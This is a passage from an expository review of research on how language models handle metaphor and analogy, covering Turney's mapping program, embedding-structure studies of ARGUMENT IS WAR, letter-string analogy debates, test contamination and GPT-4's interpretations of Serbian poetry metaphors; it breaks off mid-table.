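Turney (2008), in *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine*, tried to get the relations from text instead. The program takes only two unordered lists of words and must match them one to one. For the analogy between the solar system and the atom, one list has "solar system", "sun", "planet", "mass", "gravity", "attracts" and "revolves", and the other has "atom", "nucleus", "electron", "charge", "electromagnetism", "attracts" and "revolves".

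Turney assumed that the phrases in which two words occur together show how the words are related. His program searched 50 billion words of web pages for short phrases containing two words from the same list, such as "a sun centered solar system illustrates". It replaced the two words with X and Y to get patterns such as "X centered Y", then counted how often each pair of words occurred in each of 33,240 patterns. For example, "planet orbits the sun" and "electron orbits the nucleus" each add to their own pair's count for "X orbits the Y".

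Some patterns are common with almost any pair of words, so the program replaces each count with a weight:

weight = log [ P(pair, pattern) / (P(pair) × P(pattern)) ]

The weight is high when a pair occurs in a pattern more often than expected by chance. The program sets negative weights to zero and compresses the table to a list of 300 numbers for each word pair. The relational similarity of two pairs is the cosine between their lists, the measure Kintsch used for single words.

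The score of a mapping M is the sum of the relational similarities over all pairs of words in the source list:

score(M) = Σ sim(aᵢ : aⱼ, M(aᵢ) : M(aⱼ)), for all i < j

An example with three words from each list and invented similarities shows what happens when the program pairs the sun with the wrong word.

| Pair in the source | Correct mapping | Similarity | Sun and planet swapped | Similarity |
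|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun : planet | nucleus : electron | .8 | electron : nucleus | .2 |
| sun : gravity | nucleus : electromagnetism | .5 | electron : electromagnetism | .4 |
| planet : gravity | electron : electromagnetism | .6 | nucleus : electromagnetism | .4 |
| Total | | 1.9 | | 1.0 |

The program tries every possible mapping and keeps the one with the highest total. This is quick because seven words allow 5,040 mappings and nine words allow 362,880. Swapping two of seven words changes 11 of the 21 comparisons, but would change only two of seven if the program compared each word only with its partner. Turney suspected that this dependence among the parts helps the program find the right mapping.

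Turney wrote twenty problems, ten from scientific analogies and ten from common metaphors that Lakoff and Johnson had discussed, and 22 colleagues solved them too. The program matched Turney's intended answers on 91.5% of the words and the colleagues matched them on 87.6%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Random pairing would get about 14% right. The best program that compared words one at a time scored 55.9%. When Turney also gave such programs each word's part of speech, the best score rose to 76.8%, from a different program. Latent semantic analysis, the method behind Kintsch's word lists, scored 39.6% without the part-of-speech information.

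On the ten metaphors, the program scored 93.1% and the volunteer colleagues 90.7%. The program solved eight of the ten perfectly, but it scored only 71.4% on the mapping from war to argument, where the volunteers scored 93.5%. It placed five of the seven words correctly, which is the best score possible short of a perfect one, because one misplaced word always displaces another. "Human-level" here means the level of an average volunteer. A majority vote among the volunteers would have got every problem right.

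Unlike a reader, the program doesn't choose which things in each domain matter. Someone has already picked seven for each, and "attracts" and "revolves" even appear in both lists of the atom problem. The program also can't draw a new inference, as a reader of "Socrates was a midwife" does, because every word must have a partner and nothing is left to carry over from one domain to the other.

The program may partly be recovering mappings that people made long ago and left in the language. Physicists say that electrons "orbit" because other physicists once compared the atom with the solar system, and debaters "defend" positions because English speakers have long talked about argument as war. Recovering such mappings is still a way of learning them from text, but it would be of little use for a comparison nobody has made.

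### Producing the matching word

Turney's program chose among a handful of words. *Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models* (Czinczoll, Yannakoudakis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models could produce the matching word. Its test, SCAN, has 449 analogies drawn from 65 mappings, including Turney's twenty. In the mapping between argument and war, a debater corresponds to a combatant, a topic to a battleground and rhetoric to manoeuvre. The model had to complete sentences such as "If argument is like war, then debater is like".

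The researchers looked at each model's ten most probable next words. A model scored 1 if the right word came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and 0 if it wasn't among the ten. GPT-2 had the best average, 0.057, so it put the right word first on fewer than 6% of the items. BERT scored 0.044 on SCAN and 0.034 on its metaphors. On an older collection of word analogies, such as "France is to Paris as Germany is to Berlin", BERT scored 0.207.

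Further training on the older collection raised BERT's score to 0.592 on new items of that kind, but its score on SCAN fell from 0.044 to 0.019. BERT had evidently learned something about capitals and word endings that didn't help it match debaters with combatants. Giving the models a solved example first didn't help either. A model that had aligned the two domains would be expected to get most of the correspondences in a single mapping right, but no model did.

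These low scores are out of date, since BERT was released in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. The scoring was also strict. A model that completed the sentence with "fighter" would get no credit unless the list of accepted answers included that word, so Turney's program and the SCAN models can't be ranked against each other. A model can also represent the two domains in similar ways even if it fails to produce the right word.

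### How a model arranges war and argument

Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, examined whether language models internally arrange the concepts of war in the same pattern as the concepts of argument. They did not ask the models about metaphors. Their list has eleven pairs of concepts, including "attack" and "criticise", "defend" and "justify", "surrender" and "concede", and "weapon" and "evidence".

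The first step is to find a list of numbers, or concept vector, for each concept. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote short passages that featured, say, a military attack, and matching passages that had nothing to do with war. The researchers fed both kinds to the model under study and recorded its internal embeddings. The concept vector is the difference between the two averages:

v(attack) = average embedding with an attack − average embedding without

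The researchers always asked for passages that used words in their literal sense, so "attack" meant an armed assault and "digest" meant the body breaking down food. Phrases such as "attack her argument" never appeared. To check a concept's vector, they added it to the model's embeddings while the model was writing, which should make the concept appear in the text.

The second step is to subtract one concept vector from another in the same domain. Cowley and colleagues call the difference a move:

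move(attack → surrender) = v(surrender) − v(attack)

Subtraction cancels what the two concepts share, such as having to do with armies, and keeps what changes between them.

The third step measures how similar the moves within each domain are to one another, using 1 minus the cosine as the distance. If the two domains are arranged the same way, moves that are close together in war should correspond to moves that are close together in argument. The distances below are invented.

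| Two moves in war | Distance | Corresponding moves in argument | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| attack → surrender, defend → retreat | 0.4 | criticise → concede, justify → back down | 0.2 |
| attack → surrender, attack → weapon | 0.6 | criticise → concede, criticise → evidence | 0.5 |
| attack → surrender, weapon → ceasefire | 0.9 | criticise → concede, evidence → agree to disagree | 0.7 |

The distances differ but come in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. With all eleven pairs, each domain has 55 moves and 1,485 distances between those moves. The method never measures an angle between a war vector and an argument vector, so the two domains can lie in quite different parts of the model's space and still have a high rank correlation.

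The last step is to compare the correlation with a baseline. Even a nonsensical pairing produces a high correlation, because two moves that start from the same concept tend to be similar in any domain. The researchers therefore shuffled the pairs thousands of times, so that "attack" might go with "concede" and "weapon" with "justify", and recalculated the correlation each time. A mapping passes if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a correlation at least as high. For the metaphors and other analogies they tried, the correlation needed to pass ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, so a correlation of 0.5 would have failed in every case.

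Cowley and colleagues first tried the method on a literal case, comparing 18 words for water, such as "ice", "puddle" and "steam", with temperatures in degrees. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 for the shuffles. They then tested three of Lakoff and Johnson's conceptual metaphors at four depths in the network, and repeated everything on two models with 32 billion parameters each. The table gives the number of depths at which each metaphor passed.

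| | Gemma 2 2B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPORTANCE IS SIZE | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| ARGUMENT IS WAR | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| IDEAS ARE FOOD | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

When the researchers compared the concept vectors directly, without using moves, they found IMPORTANCE IS SIZE in every model, IDEAS ARE FOOD in none, and ARGUMENT IS WAR in almost none. They take this to mean that the agreement lies in the part of the meaning the metaphor concerns, and that the rest of the meaning hides this agreement until it is subtracted.

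### How far the alignment can be trusted

ARGUMENT IS WAR is the most robust of the three results. It still passed at every depth in Gemma after the researchers removed the 30% of pairs with the least effective concept vectors. IDEAS ARE FOOD is fragile. It failed at one depth in Gemma as soon as they removed a single pair, "swallow" and "accept", and it failed at every depth in Qwen after the first removal. Many concept vectors in the larger models were also poor. Of the 94 vectors for the metaphors and for a set of professions, 29 did not make Qwen write about the intended concept at any strength.

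IMPORTANCE IS SIZE passes easily, but this may not show much, because both of its word lists are ordered scales, one running from "microscopic" to "colossal" and the other from "trivial" to "momentous". To keep neighbouring words distinct, the researchers told Gemini each word's neighbours on its scale, for example that "small" lies between "tiny" and "medium-sized". Any two ordered scales should match each other better than they match a shuffled one. A scale of ages might therefore match importance as well as size does, and comparing the two would test whether the model links importance to size in particular.

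The most awkward result concerns professions. Cowley and colleagues used five professions that share the same six roles, so that the doctor, patient and clinic of medicine match the lawyer, client and law firm of law. This is close to a textbook case of structure mapping, with clear relations and one-to-one correspondence, but only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions passed the test in Gemma. The researchers suggest that the professions are so similar that other resemblances obscure the analogy. In Gemma's embeddings, two professions are indeed closer than war is to argument. The test also has little statistical power because it uses only six roles.

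Ordinary English usage would explain the failure at least as well. English speakers often describe arguments in words from war, but they don't describe lawsuits in words from dentistry. Cowley and colleagues kept "attack her argument" out of their passages, but that controlled only the text they used to build the concept vectors. The models had already been trained on ordinary English, where "attack" often means criticize and "digest" often means understand. Even in a passage about an armed attack, the model's embedding of "attack" may carry traces of its other use. The war words could then fall into the same pattern as the argument words because they are partly argument words themselves.

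This explanation has some support. If "attack" and "criticise" share part of their meaning, corresponding moves should point in slightly similar directions, and they did for all three metaphors. The cosines were only 0.11 to 0.23 at the middle depth of Gemma that the researchers used for their main results, but they were larger than in 95% of the shuffles. Cowley and colleagues emphasise how small these cosines are, and rightly say that a single shared direction can't account for most of the agreement. But the rival explanation doesn't need a single direction, since each war word would carry its own traces.

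Training on text has produced something like the mapping, because nobody gave the models a list of correspondences. The models may have aligned the two domains themselves, or they may have absorbed an alignment that speakers had already made. To find out which, researchers could build a mapping between domains that English speakers have never connected, check that people find it sensible, and run the same test.

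Unlike Turney's program, the method doesn't search for the best mapping. Eleven pairs allow about 40 million possible pairings, and almost two million of them could fit better than a mapping that only just passes. The result also describes how the models store concepts, and Cowley and colleagues say they haven't shown that a model uses this arrangement when it interprets a sentence. To show that, one would have to disturb the arrangement and see whether the interpretations go wrong.

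### A direction that marks metaphor

Li and colleagues, whose Fig-QA scores for open models came up earlier, did disturb the embeddings, but to study a different question. They gave models pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry", and asked whether each was literal or metaphorical. They then copied the model's internal state at one position from the first sentence into the second and checked whether the answer changed. Much of the information behind the answer was at the full stop, after the model had processed the whole sentence.

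At that position, metaphorical and literal sentences formed two fairly distinct groups. Subtracting the average of one group from the average of the other gives a direction in the model's space, and moving a sentence along this direction can change how the model labels it. On adjective phrases that the models had labelled wrongly, this corrected between 54% and 88% of the errors, depending on the model.

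The push also changed what the models wrote. Llama 3.1 8B normally explained "icy" in "icy pavement" as "extremely cold and slippery". After the push towards metaphor, it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". Pushing from literal to metaphorical succeeded in 26% to 52% of cases, while pushing from metaphorical to literal succeeded in only 3% to 28%. Another model judged whether each change had succeeded, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 79 of 100 checked items.

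This direction indicates only whether some word in a sentence is figurative, in the same way for "icy welcome" as for "sleepy town", so it isn't a mapping. It doesn't connect coldness with unfriendliness. The model already had that connection, presumably as a second meaning of "icy", and the push only made the model use it. Similarly, a person can know that "The atom is like a solar system" is figurative without knowing what corresponds to the electron.

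Li and colleagues also found that apt and inapt paraphrases of the shortened Fig-QA metaphors separate in the same way. This comes closer to showing interpretation, because a model can't tell that "difficult" suits "The puzzle is rocket science" without some idea of what the metaphor means. But the separation appears after the model has determined whether the paraphrase fits, so it doesn't show how the model did so. It might also reflect a general difference between right and wrong statements, since Marks and Tegmark, whose work Li and colleagues built on, had found a similar direction separating true from false sentences.

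### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

It is hard to tell whether a model interprets an established metaphor by aligning two domains or from memory, so some researchers test analogy with material that has no meaning. In a letter-string problem, the model is given an example of one string changing into another and must apply the same change to a new string. Suppose an invented alphabet runs m, q, a, t, z. If "m q a" becomes "m q t", then "q a t" should become "q a z", because the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

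Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including letter strings and a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, which Holyoak had also used in metaphor studies with students. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell disputed this in 2024. When they reordered the alphabet in letter-string problems, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did much worse, while people did about as well as before. They took this to mean that the models had relied on familiarity with the usual alphabet.

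Webb and his co-authors replied in 2025 that scrambled alphabets also require counting along an unfamiliar sequence, which language models did poorly. When they let models write and run code to count, the results improved. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether counting is part of the ability being tested. Lewis and Mitchell were asking how general the models' reasoning is, and a model that can apply a rule only with help in counting does have a less general skill. Counting matters little for metaphor, though, since understanding that a job is a jail doesn't require it.

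Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) repeated the scrambled test with newer models in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. They used 600 problems based on neighbouring letters and 600 based on every second letter.

| Model | Neighbouring letters (%) | Every second letter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
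| Qwen3.8 27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |

In Webb and colleagues' 2025 study, people scored 51.5% on the problems with every second letter. Long and colleagues tested no people and used only one scrambled alphabet. Still, GPT-5.4 got nearly everything right, so the failure Lewis and Mitchell found was a limit of particular models. The weaker models had trouble mainly with certain tasks. Qwen, for example, solved only 3% of the problems that required repairing a faulty sequence with gaps of two.

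GPT-5.4 scored 99.17% at its highest reasoning setting and 89.33% at its lowest, which suggests that part of its ability comes from reasoning before it answers. Cowley and colleagues instead examined a pattern present in the model whether or not anyone asks about it. A model with no stored alignment between two domains could still build one while reasoning. After pretraining, labs also train such models extensively to reason, so GPT-5.4's score is weak evidence of what a model can learn from predicting words alone.

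The letter problems also leave out the hardest part of understanding a metaphor. A reader who hears that an obsession is a tumour has to decide which of the many facts about tumours matter. In the letter problems, the last letter of one string obviously corresponds to the last letter of the other, and the few relations involved are exact.

Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models*, raise a more general objection. They argue that language models only "function as" people do, producing the right outputs through different inner workings, as an aeroplane flies without flapping like a bird. They propose checking whether a system itself follows Gentner's principles, such as one-to-one correspondence. That matters for a theory of how people understand metaphors, but a program that reached the same correspondences by another route would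 still have a mapping. The evidence so far doesn't settle which route language models take.

### Stories with the same moral

Stories are closer to metaphor than letter strings are, because a reader has to find the common structure. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, used short stories that crowdworkers had written to illustrate proverbs. In one, a business owner looks back on hard times and compares them to the furnace that purifies gold. In a matching story, repeated obstacles make a young presenter stronger. The model had to rank a set of stories by how well they paralleled the first. Some of the wrong ones resembled it on the surface but had a different moral.

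The researchers tested small Llama models by asking them directly and by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the matching stories from the models' internal embeddings. Both methods gave a mean average precision of about 0.35, where 1 means that every matching story ranks above every non-matching one. In comparisons of one matching story with one non-matching story, the small models' direct answers ranked the matching one higher in 45% to 49% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. Asked directly, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 0.82.

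This is good evidence that large models from late 2025 could often recognise when stories with different details shared a structure. It isn't quite evidence of a mapping, because a model could summarise the moral of each story and compare the summaries without pairing Lily with the business owner. Glucksberg's category account of metaphor works in much the same way, with the moral as the category that both stories belong to.

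The title's claim, that models know more than they say, comes from another task in the same study, finding parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons. A probe scored 0.93 on a small Llama model that scored only 0.18 when asked. But parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The researchers also shuffled the candidates when they questioned the models, which removed the distance clue that was available to the probe. The gap between the probe's score and the model's is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge of analogies.

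### Asking for the mapping

If a model can align two domains but doesn't do so unprompted, instructions might help. Ben Prystawski and colleagues (2023) tried step-by-step prompts based on psychological accounts of metaphor. *Conceptual Metaphor Theory as a Prompting Paradigm for Large Language Models* (Kramer, 2025) reports that these prompts made interpretations more accurate. Kramer then tested a broader version of the idea, using a prompt that explains what source and target domains are, tells the model to map elements of one onto the other, and gives three worked examples: "time is money", "he has a heart of stone" and "the world is a stage".

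Kramer gave 100 tasks to four small models (2 to 7 billion parameters), with and without the prompt. Some tasks asked the models to explain metaphors, and others asked them to explain subjects such as the immune system. Llama 3.3 70B scored the answers from 1 to 5. According to the abstract, the prompt improved results on every kind of task, but Kramer reports in the conclusion that Gemma 2 was inconsistent when interpreting metaphors in passages and that Mistral improved little at identifying metaphors.

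Even the gains are hard to interpret. The judge saw both answers side by side, labelled "Baseline" and "CMT-prompted" (for conceptual metaphor theory), which revealed which one was supposed to be better. One criterion was how completely an answer linked source and target, which the prompt had instructed one group of models to do. Kramer also reports particular gains on Shakespeare's "All the world's a stage", but "the world is a stage" was one of the prompt's worked examples. A fair test would hide the labels and use questions with fixed answers, such as those in Fig-QA.

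In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven language models for new product features. In half of the requests, they named a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus for a backpack, and asked for one of its properties to be applied to the product. In the other half, they asked for a feature that met a user need. A model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and about a thousand other people rated them without knowing who had produced them. Naming a source raised the average originality rating of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93 out of 5. The models' ideas were rated more original than people's on average, but naming a source gave the models no overall gain.

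The models did use the sources, but differently from people. One of the researchers scored 1,400 of the ideas on a scale from 1 (copying an appearance) to 5 (copying a mechanism). People's ideas mostly scored near the bottom and the models' near the top. For a car inspired by a pickle, people suggested bumpy green paint, while a model suggested tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. For a backpack inspired by a cactus, people suggested thorns to deter thieves, while a model suggested spines that collect water from the air and store it.

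Since the pairs were random, the models were unlikely to be repeating established figures of speech, as they could have been with ARGUMENT IS WAR. Their mappings include relations, such as the spine collecting water for the backpack as it does for the cactus. But inventing something from a pair is easier than understanding a metaphor, because any property of a cactus would do if it led to something useful. Someone who hears a colleague called a cactus has to work out which property the speaker had in mind, which is probably its thorns.

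## Can models interpret metaphors they have not met in training?

A language model can get "my job is a jail" right by recalling a stored sense of "jail", as people do with conventional metaphors in Bowdle and Gentner's account. Testing whether a model can interpret metaphors therefore requires ones that were not in its training text, because it can't recall their meanings.

Metaphors that a model has not met in training are hard to find. Outsiders can seldom check the training text. Ichien and colleagues point out that the metaphors that become conventional are generally those that people found especially apt, so good metaphors tend to be in print already. Psychologists can write new ones, but a 2006 study by Jones and Estes suggests that metaphors invented for experiments are typically weak. A model may fail on a weak metaphor because the sentence has no good interpretation.

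### Test items in the training data

Liu and colleagues published Fig-QA on 23 June 2022. OpenAI's training data for GPT-4 ended in September 2021, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have got its Fig-QA score by memorising the answers. But if a model was trained on web text collected since mid-2022, its training data could include the sentences together with their interpretations. The shortened items that Li and colleagues used in 2026 only partly avoid this problem, because the interpretations still came from Fig-QA.

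Nobody seems to have measured how much of Fig-QA has leaked, but researchers have measured leaks in other tests. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a finding that only 1.1% of the development questions in WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun questions, appeared online or in a standard web archive between 2020 and 2023. WinoGrande's creators had also kept the test answers private. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a rate of 13.8% for 513 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. These leaks raised scores by an estimated 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject area. Rewording 100 questions to refer to things indirectly lowered accuracy by an average of 7 points, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Some of that drop probably reflects harder wording rather than the loss of memorized answers.

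A short, famous test can leak into training data more completely. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could accurately recall items from four widely used psychological questionnaires and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score.

One way to check whether test material leaked into a model's training data is to withhold the information that a question requires. *LingGym* (2025) did this with questions about the grammar of particular languages. Given only the raw sentences, every model still scored above the 25% expected from guessing, and larger models scored higher. The researchers take this as a sign that the languages were in the training data, although clues in the answer options could also explain the scores.

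### Metaphors from Serbian poetry

Ichien and colleagues looked for metaphors that were good but obscure. A literary expert chose 55 metaphors from about 65 Serbian poems of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and the researchers recast them in the form "X is Y", as in "A cemetery is a sad theatre". Native speakers rated the originals as highly apt, though the metaphors were not widely known among them. Two translators translated them into English, and a third checked the results.

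The researchers then tested whether the metaphors had been in GPT-4's training data. It recognised a paper that discussed some of them, but couldn't name any and offered unrelated ones instead. In Serbian, it responded that it could analyse 14 of the poems, but when the researchers gave it those 14 with the relevant lines removed, it couldn't restore any of the lines. Finally, they searched Google for the exact English sentences and found 19 of the 55 in pages published before 2022. "Love is radiance", for example, occurs in a 2016 poem by Miklos Zoltai. A model may have been trained on a line that it can't recite, so the first two checks are only limited evidence that the metaphors were new to GPT-4.

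In late March 2023, GPT-4 interpreted all 55 metaphors and 55 reversed versions, such as "Radiance is love". Each interpretation came from a new chat, so earlier answers couldn't help. For comparison, 39 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, interpreted each metaphor in one of its two forms. The instructions called the sentences "expressions" and never mentioned metaphor. Three undergraduates, who didn't know a machine was involved, rated every interpretation. They scored an interpretation 2 if it gave the target an apt property of the source, 1 if the property was less suitable, and 0 if it was blank or made no comparison.

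GPT-4 scored higher than all 39 students. The researchers analysed the ratings with a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges, metaphors and participants. Each coefficient in the table converts to a change in the odds of a higher rating.

| Comparison | Coefficient | p | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rather than a student | 1.94 | .045 | about 7 times |
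| Original rather than reversed order | 0.383 | < .001 | about 1.5 times |
| English version found online rather than not | 0.379 | .022 | about 1.5 times |

The first coefficient is 1.94 in the journal but .194 in a preprint by Ichien and colleagues, with the same p-value. The journal's figure is almost certainly correct, because the smaller coefficient would imply a margin of error so narrow that GPT-4's 330 ratings could barely produce it, even if all the students were equally good.

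The advantage is large but uncertain, because GPT-4 counts as one participant. If it were another student, it would have a 1 in 40 chance of scoring highest. Some of the gap may also reflect effort, since the students were earning course credit and 22% of the ratings of their answers were 0, compared with about 2% for GPT-4's. The judges agreed moderately about the students' answers (kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .41 to .57) but much less about GPT-4's (.11 to .30). Ichien and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of GPT-4 answers. A more likely reason is that nearly all of GPT-4's answers were good, which leaves little variation for judges to agree about.

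GPT-4's lead over the students was about the same whether or not a metaphor had turned up online (p = .81 for a difference). That is some evidence against recall, but GPT-4 gave only 38 interpretations of metaphors that had turned up online, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. The students also scored higher on the metaphors found online, though few of them can have read Zoltai's poem. These metaphors may be more natural comparisons, which more than one poet would think of.

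An exact search also can't find the same idea expressed in other words. One of the test sentences, "Old age is winter", belongs to an old family of metaphors that treat a lifetime as a year. A model that had never met the sentence could still interpret it by extending that pattern. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could interpret sentences it had not memorised, but weaker evidence that it could connect two domains for the first time.

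### Reversed metaphors

People often interpret a reversed metaphor, such as "A butterfly is a man", in its original order. One student described how men develop in stages before they fulfil their promise, which makes the butterfly the source again. The students did this for 50% of the reversed metaphors and GPT-4 for 56%, and GPT-4 tended to do it for the same sentences as the students (the correlation was .79). For example, GPT-4 took "Radiance is love" to mean that love can illuminate and transform our lives. But it interpreted "A sad theatre is a cemetery" in the order given, as a statement about a theatre that has become desolate.

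Ichien and colleagues explain the reversals with the philosopher Paul Grice's cooperative principle, the idea that hearers assume a speaker is trying to say something sensible. An interpreter who ignored word order and only combined the associations of "radiance" and "love" would also produce some of these readings. It probably would not produce the theatre reading, though, and GPT-4 kept the new order 44% of the time. The close match with the students could come from the sentences, since some make sense in either direction and others in only one.

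### New poems

A model is less likely to recall a whole unpublished poem than a single sentence. Ichien and colleagues gave GPT-4 eight short English poems, six unpublished and two published since 2022. Keith Holyoak, one of the researchers, and the poet Koon Woon wrote three each, and Amanda Gorman and Jay Parini wrote one each. GPT-4 responded that it couldn't identify any of them.

Woon, who also edits poetry, acted as critic without knowing that a machine had written the interpretations. He graded the first seven "excellent" and the last "good", and judged that all of them captured the poem's meaning. According to the preprint, the poets who wrote seven of the poems also found the interpretations of their own work highly accurate. In Holyoak's "A Skimming Stone", GPT-4 recognised the stone as a figure for life and mortality. Asked whether the speaker resembled the child or the stone,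 it answered that the speaker moves from one to the other, as Holyoak had intended.

Woon found the interpretations weak at conveying how a poem feels. He compared them to a well-presented meal "without zesty taste" and wondered whether an AI program had written them. He was much harsher about two poems GPT-4 had composed.

GPT-4's ability to interpret poems it can't have seen is impressive, but the evaluation is small. Woon was a single critic, he graded his own three poems first, and he had no human interpretations to grade alongside GPT-4's. Holyoak's verdict on his own poems was not blind. A poem of 10 to 29 lines also contains many hints about its metaphors, which the isolated Serbian sentences lacked.

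Using models as judges would make larger studies cheaper but less reliable. In *Poller* (2026), people gave GPT-4-Turbo's interpretations of poems an average of 79.08 out of 100. Nine models then scored the same interpretations, and the one closest to the human average gave them 87.66.

### Colour and politics

Models have compared less well with people in later studies, though none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes surveys in which people and ChatGPT interpreted metaphors about colour. Adults with and without colour blindness associated very similar colours with new words and abstract ideas. ChatGPT struggled with novel colour metaphors and with inverted ones, and painters did best on the novel ones. In AIhub's *Statistical or embodied* (2026), Douglas Guilbeault, one of the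 researchers, calls colour a controlled setting for testing whether models can go considerably beyond their training data. The painters' advantage suggests that handling colours helps, but painters may also have read and talked more about colour than other people.

*Can LLMs Interpret Figurative Language as Humans Do?* (Bollepally, Sloman-Moll and Yamauchi, 2026) compares people with GPT-4 and three smaller models. But it uses ratings of 240 sentences on traits such as sarcasm and slang, which provide little evidence about how models interpret new metaphors.

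In *Language Models and the Magic of Metaphor*, Mazzoli, Suozzi and Lebani (2025) collected 2,540 interpretations of 140 metaphors from debates in the Italian Chamber of Deputies between 2008 and 2022. The 120 Italian speakers who took part explained the metaphors in their own words. They also rated from 1 to 5 how often they heard each expression used with that metaphorical meaning. "Demographic explosion" averaged 4.86, while a sentence in which the Republic was becoming a mosquito coil for businesses averaged 2.40.

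The researchers wrote two wrong interpretations of each metaphor, one literal and one with the opposite meaning. For a "bureaucratic elephant", the literal one was that it has a long trunk. For a "safe of excellences", the opposite one was that it contains things of little value. A model got a point each time it gave a human interpretation at least as high a probability as each of the wrong ones. Guessing would score 33%.

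The six models, all fairly small and either trained on Italian or adapted to it, scored between 39% and 47%. Among the four Minerva models, which differed in size, the larger ones chose the opposite meaning less often. But after excluding those answers, the researchers couldn't rule out that the three larger Minerva models were choosing at random between the human interpretation and the literal one.

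All six models tended to do better on more conventional metaphors, as one would expect if recall helped. The correlation was .33 for the smallest Minerva and .21 for the largest, and it was too weak to be reliable for GePpeTto. Mazzoli and colleagues suggest that larger models depend less on familiarity because they generalise better. That is possible, but the correlations are all weak, and the largest Minerva was still right less than half the time.

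The low scores probably understate what the models had learned, because a human interpretation in unusual words can score lower than a wrong one in common words. Holtzman and colleagues found the same problem in multiple-choice tests. But the debates are public, so the models may have been trained on some of the metaphors. Mazzoli and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish interpretation from memory without access to the training data.

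### Is a metaphor as new to a model as to a reader?

Researchers usually call a metaphor novel because people find it so. Whether the metaphor is also unexpected to a model is a separate question, and one can measure it as surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −log P(word | the words before it)

With natural logarithms, a word that the model gives a probability of 0.44 has a surprisal of 0.82, and a word with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9.

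In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) compared metaphor novelty with surprisal from several sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Their largest collection had 15,155 metaphorical words from fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. Crowdworkers had repeatedly picked the most novel and the most conventional of four such words shown in context, and only 353 words counted as novel. Two smaller collections used each word in both a novel and a conventional metaphor. Linguists wrote one for a study of brain responses, and GPT-4o wrote the other.

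The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen novel metaphor has a higher surprisal than a randomly chosen conventional one, where 50% would mean no connection between novelty and surprisal. Each cell lists the figure for the smallest model in the family, then the largest.

| Model family | Ordinary text (%) | Same words, by linguists (%) | Same words, by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 → 78.3 | 63.8 → 70.7 | 75.6 → 79.4 |
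| Llama 3 | 76.6 → 74.4 | 72.5 → 74.2 | 75.4 → 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 79.9 → 73.5 | 68.7 → 75.2 | 69.1 → 76.8 |

In ordinary text, larger models agree less with people about which metaphors are novel, but in the other two collections they agree more. Momen and colleagues suspect the difference comes from rare words. People tend to rate a metaphor as novel when its word is uncommon, but larger models predict uncommon words better, so their surprisal is lower. Using the same word in novel and familiar metaphors removes this effect.

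Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, tested the explanation on Pythia, a family of eight models trained on the same public text. A word's rarity in general English had a correlation of .66 with the novelty ratings, higher than that of surprisal from any of the models. They also followed the smallest Pythia through training. After only 128 steps, its surprisal had a correlation of .95 with word frequency in the text it had been trained on so far, and its correlation with novelty peaked at .62. By the end of training, the correlation with frequency had fallen to about .60 and the correlation with novelty to about .45.

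Researchers who select "novel" metaphors by human ratings may be selecting for rare words rather than unfamiliar connections between domains. Surprisal can't replace the ratings, because nonsense also has high surprisal. Momen and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which BERT gave novel metaphors lower probabilities than conventional ones but didn't clearly separate the novel ones from nonsense.

### What a decisive test would need

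A test could settle much of this if people wrote its items after the model's training data ended, and if word association led to the wrong answer. Consider an invented pair:

- Her advice was a snowplough on a blocked road.
- Her advice was a snowplough on a clear road.

The answers are "Her advice helped" and "Her advice made no difference". "Clear" is a word of praise for advice and "blocked" suggests failure, so a model relying on the changed word would get both sentences wrong. To get them right, it has to match the advice with the plough and the woman's listeners with the traffic, and recognise that a plough is useful only where there is snow. In Fig-QA's oak and plywood sentences, by contrast, the last word's associations already point to the right answer.

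Different strategies would produce different scores on such items.

| Strategy | Single items right (%) | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|
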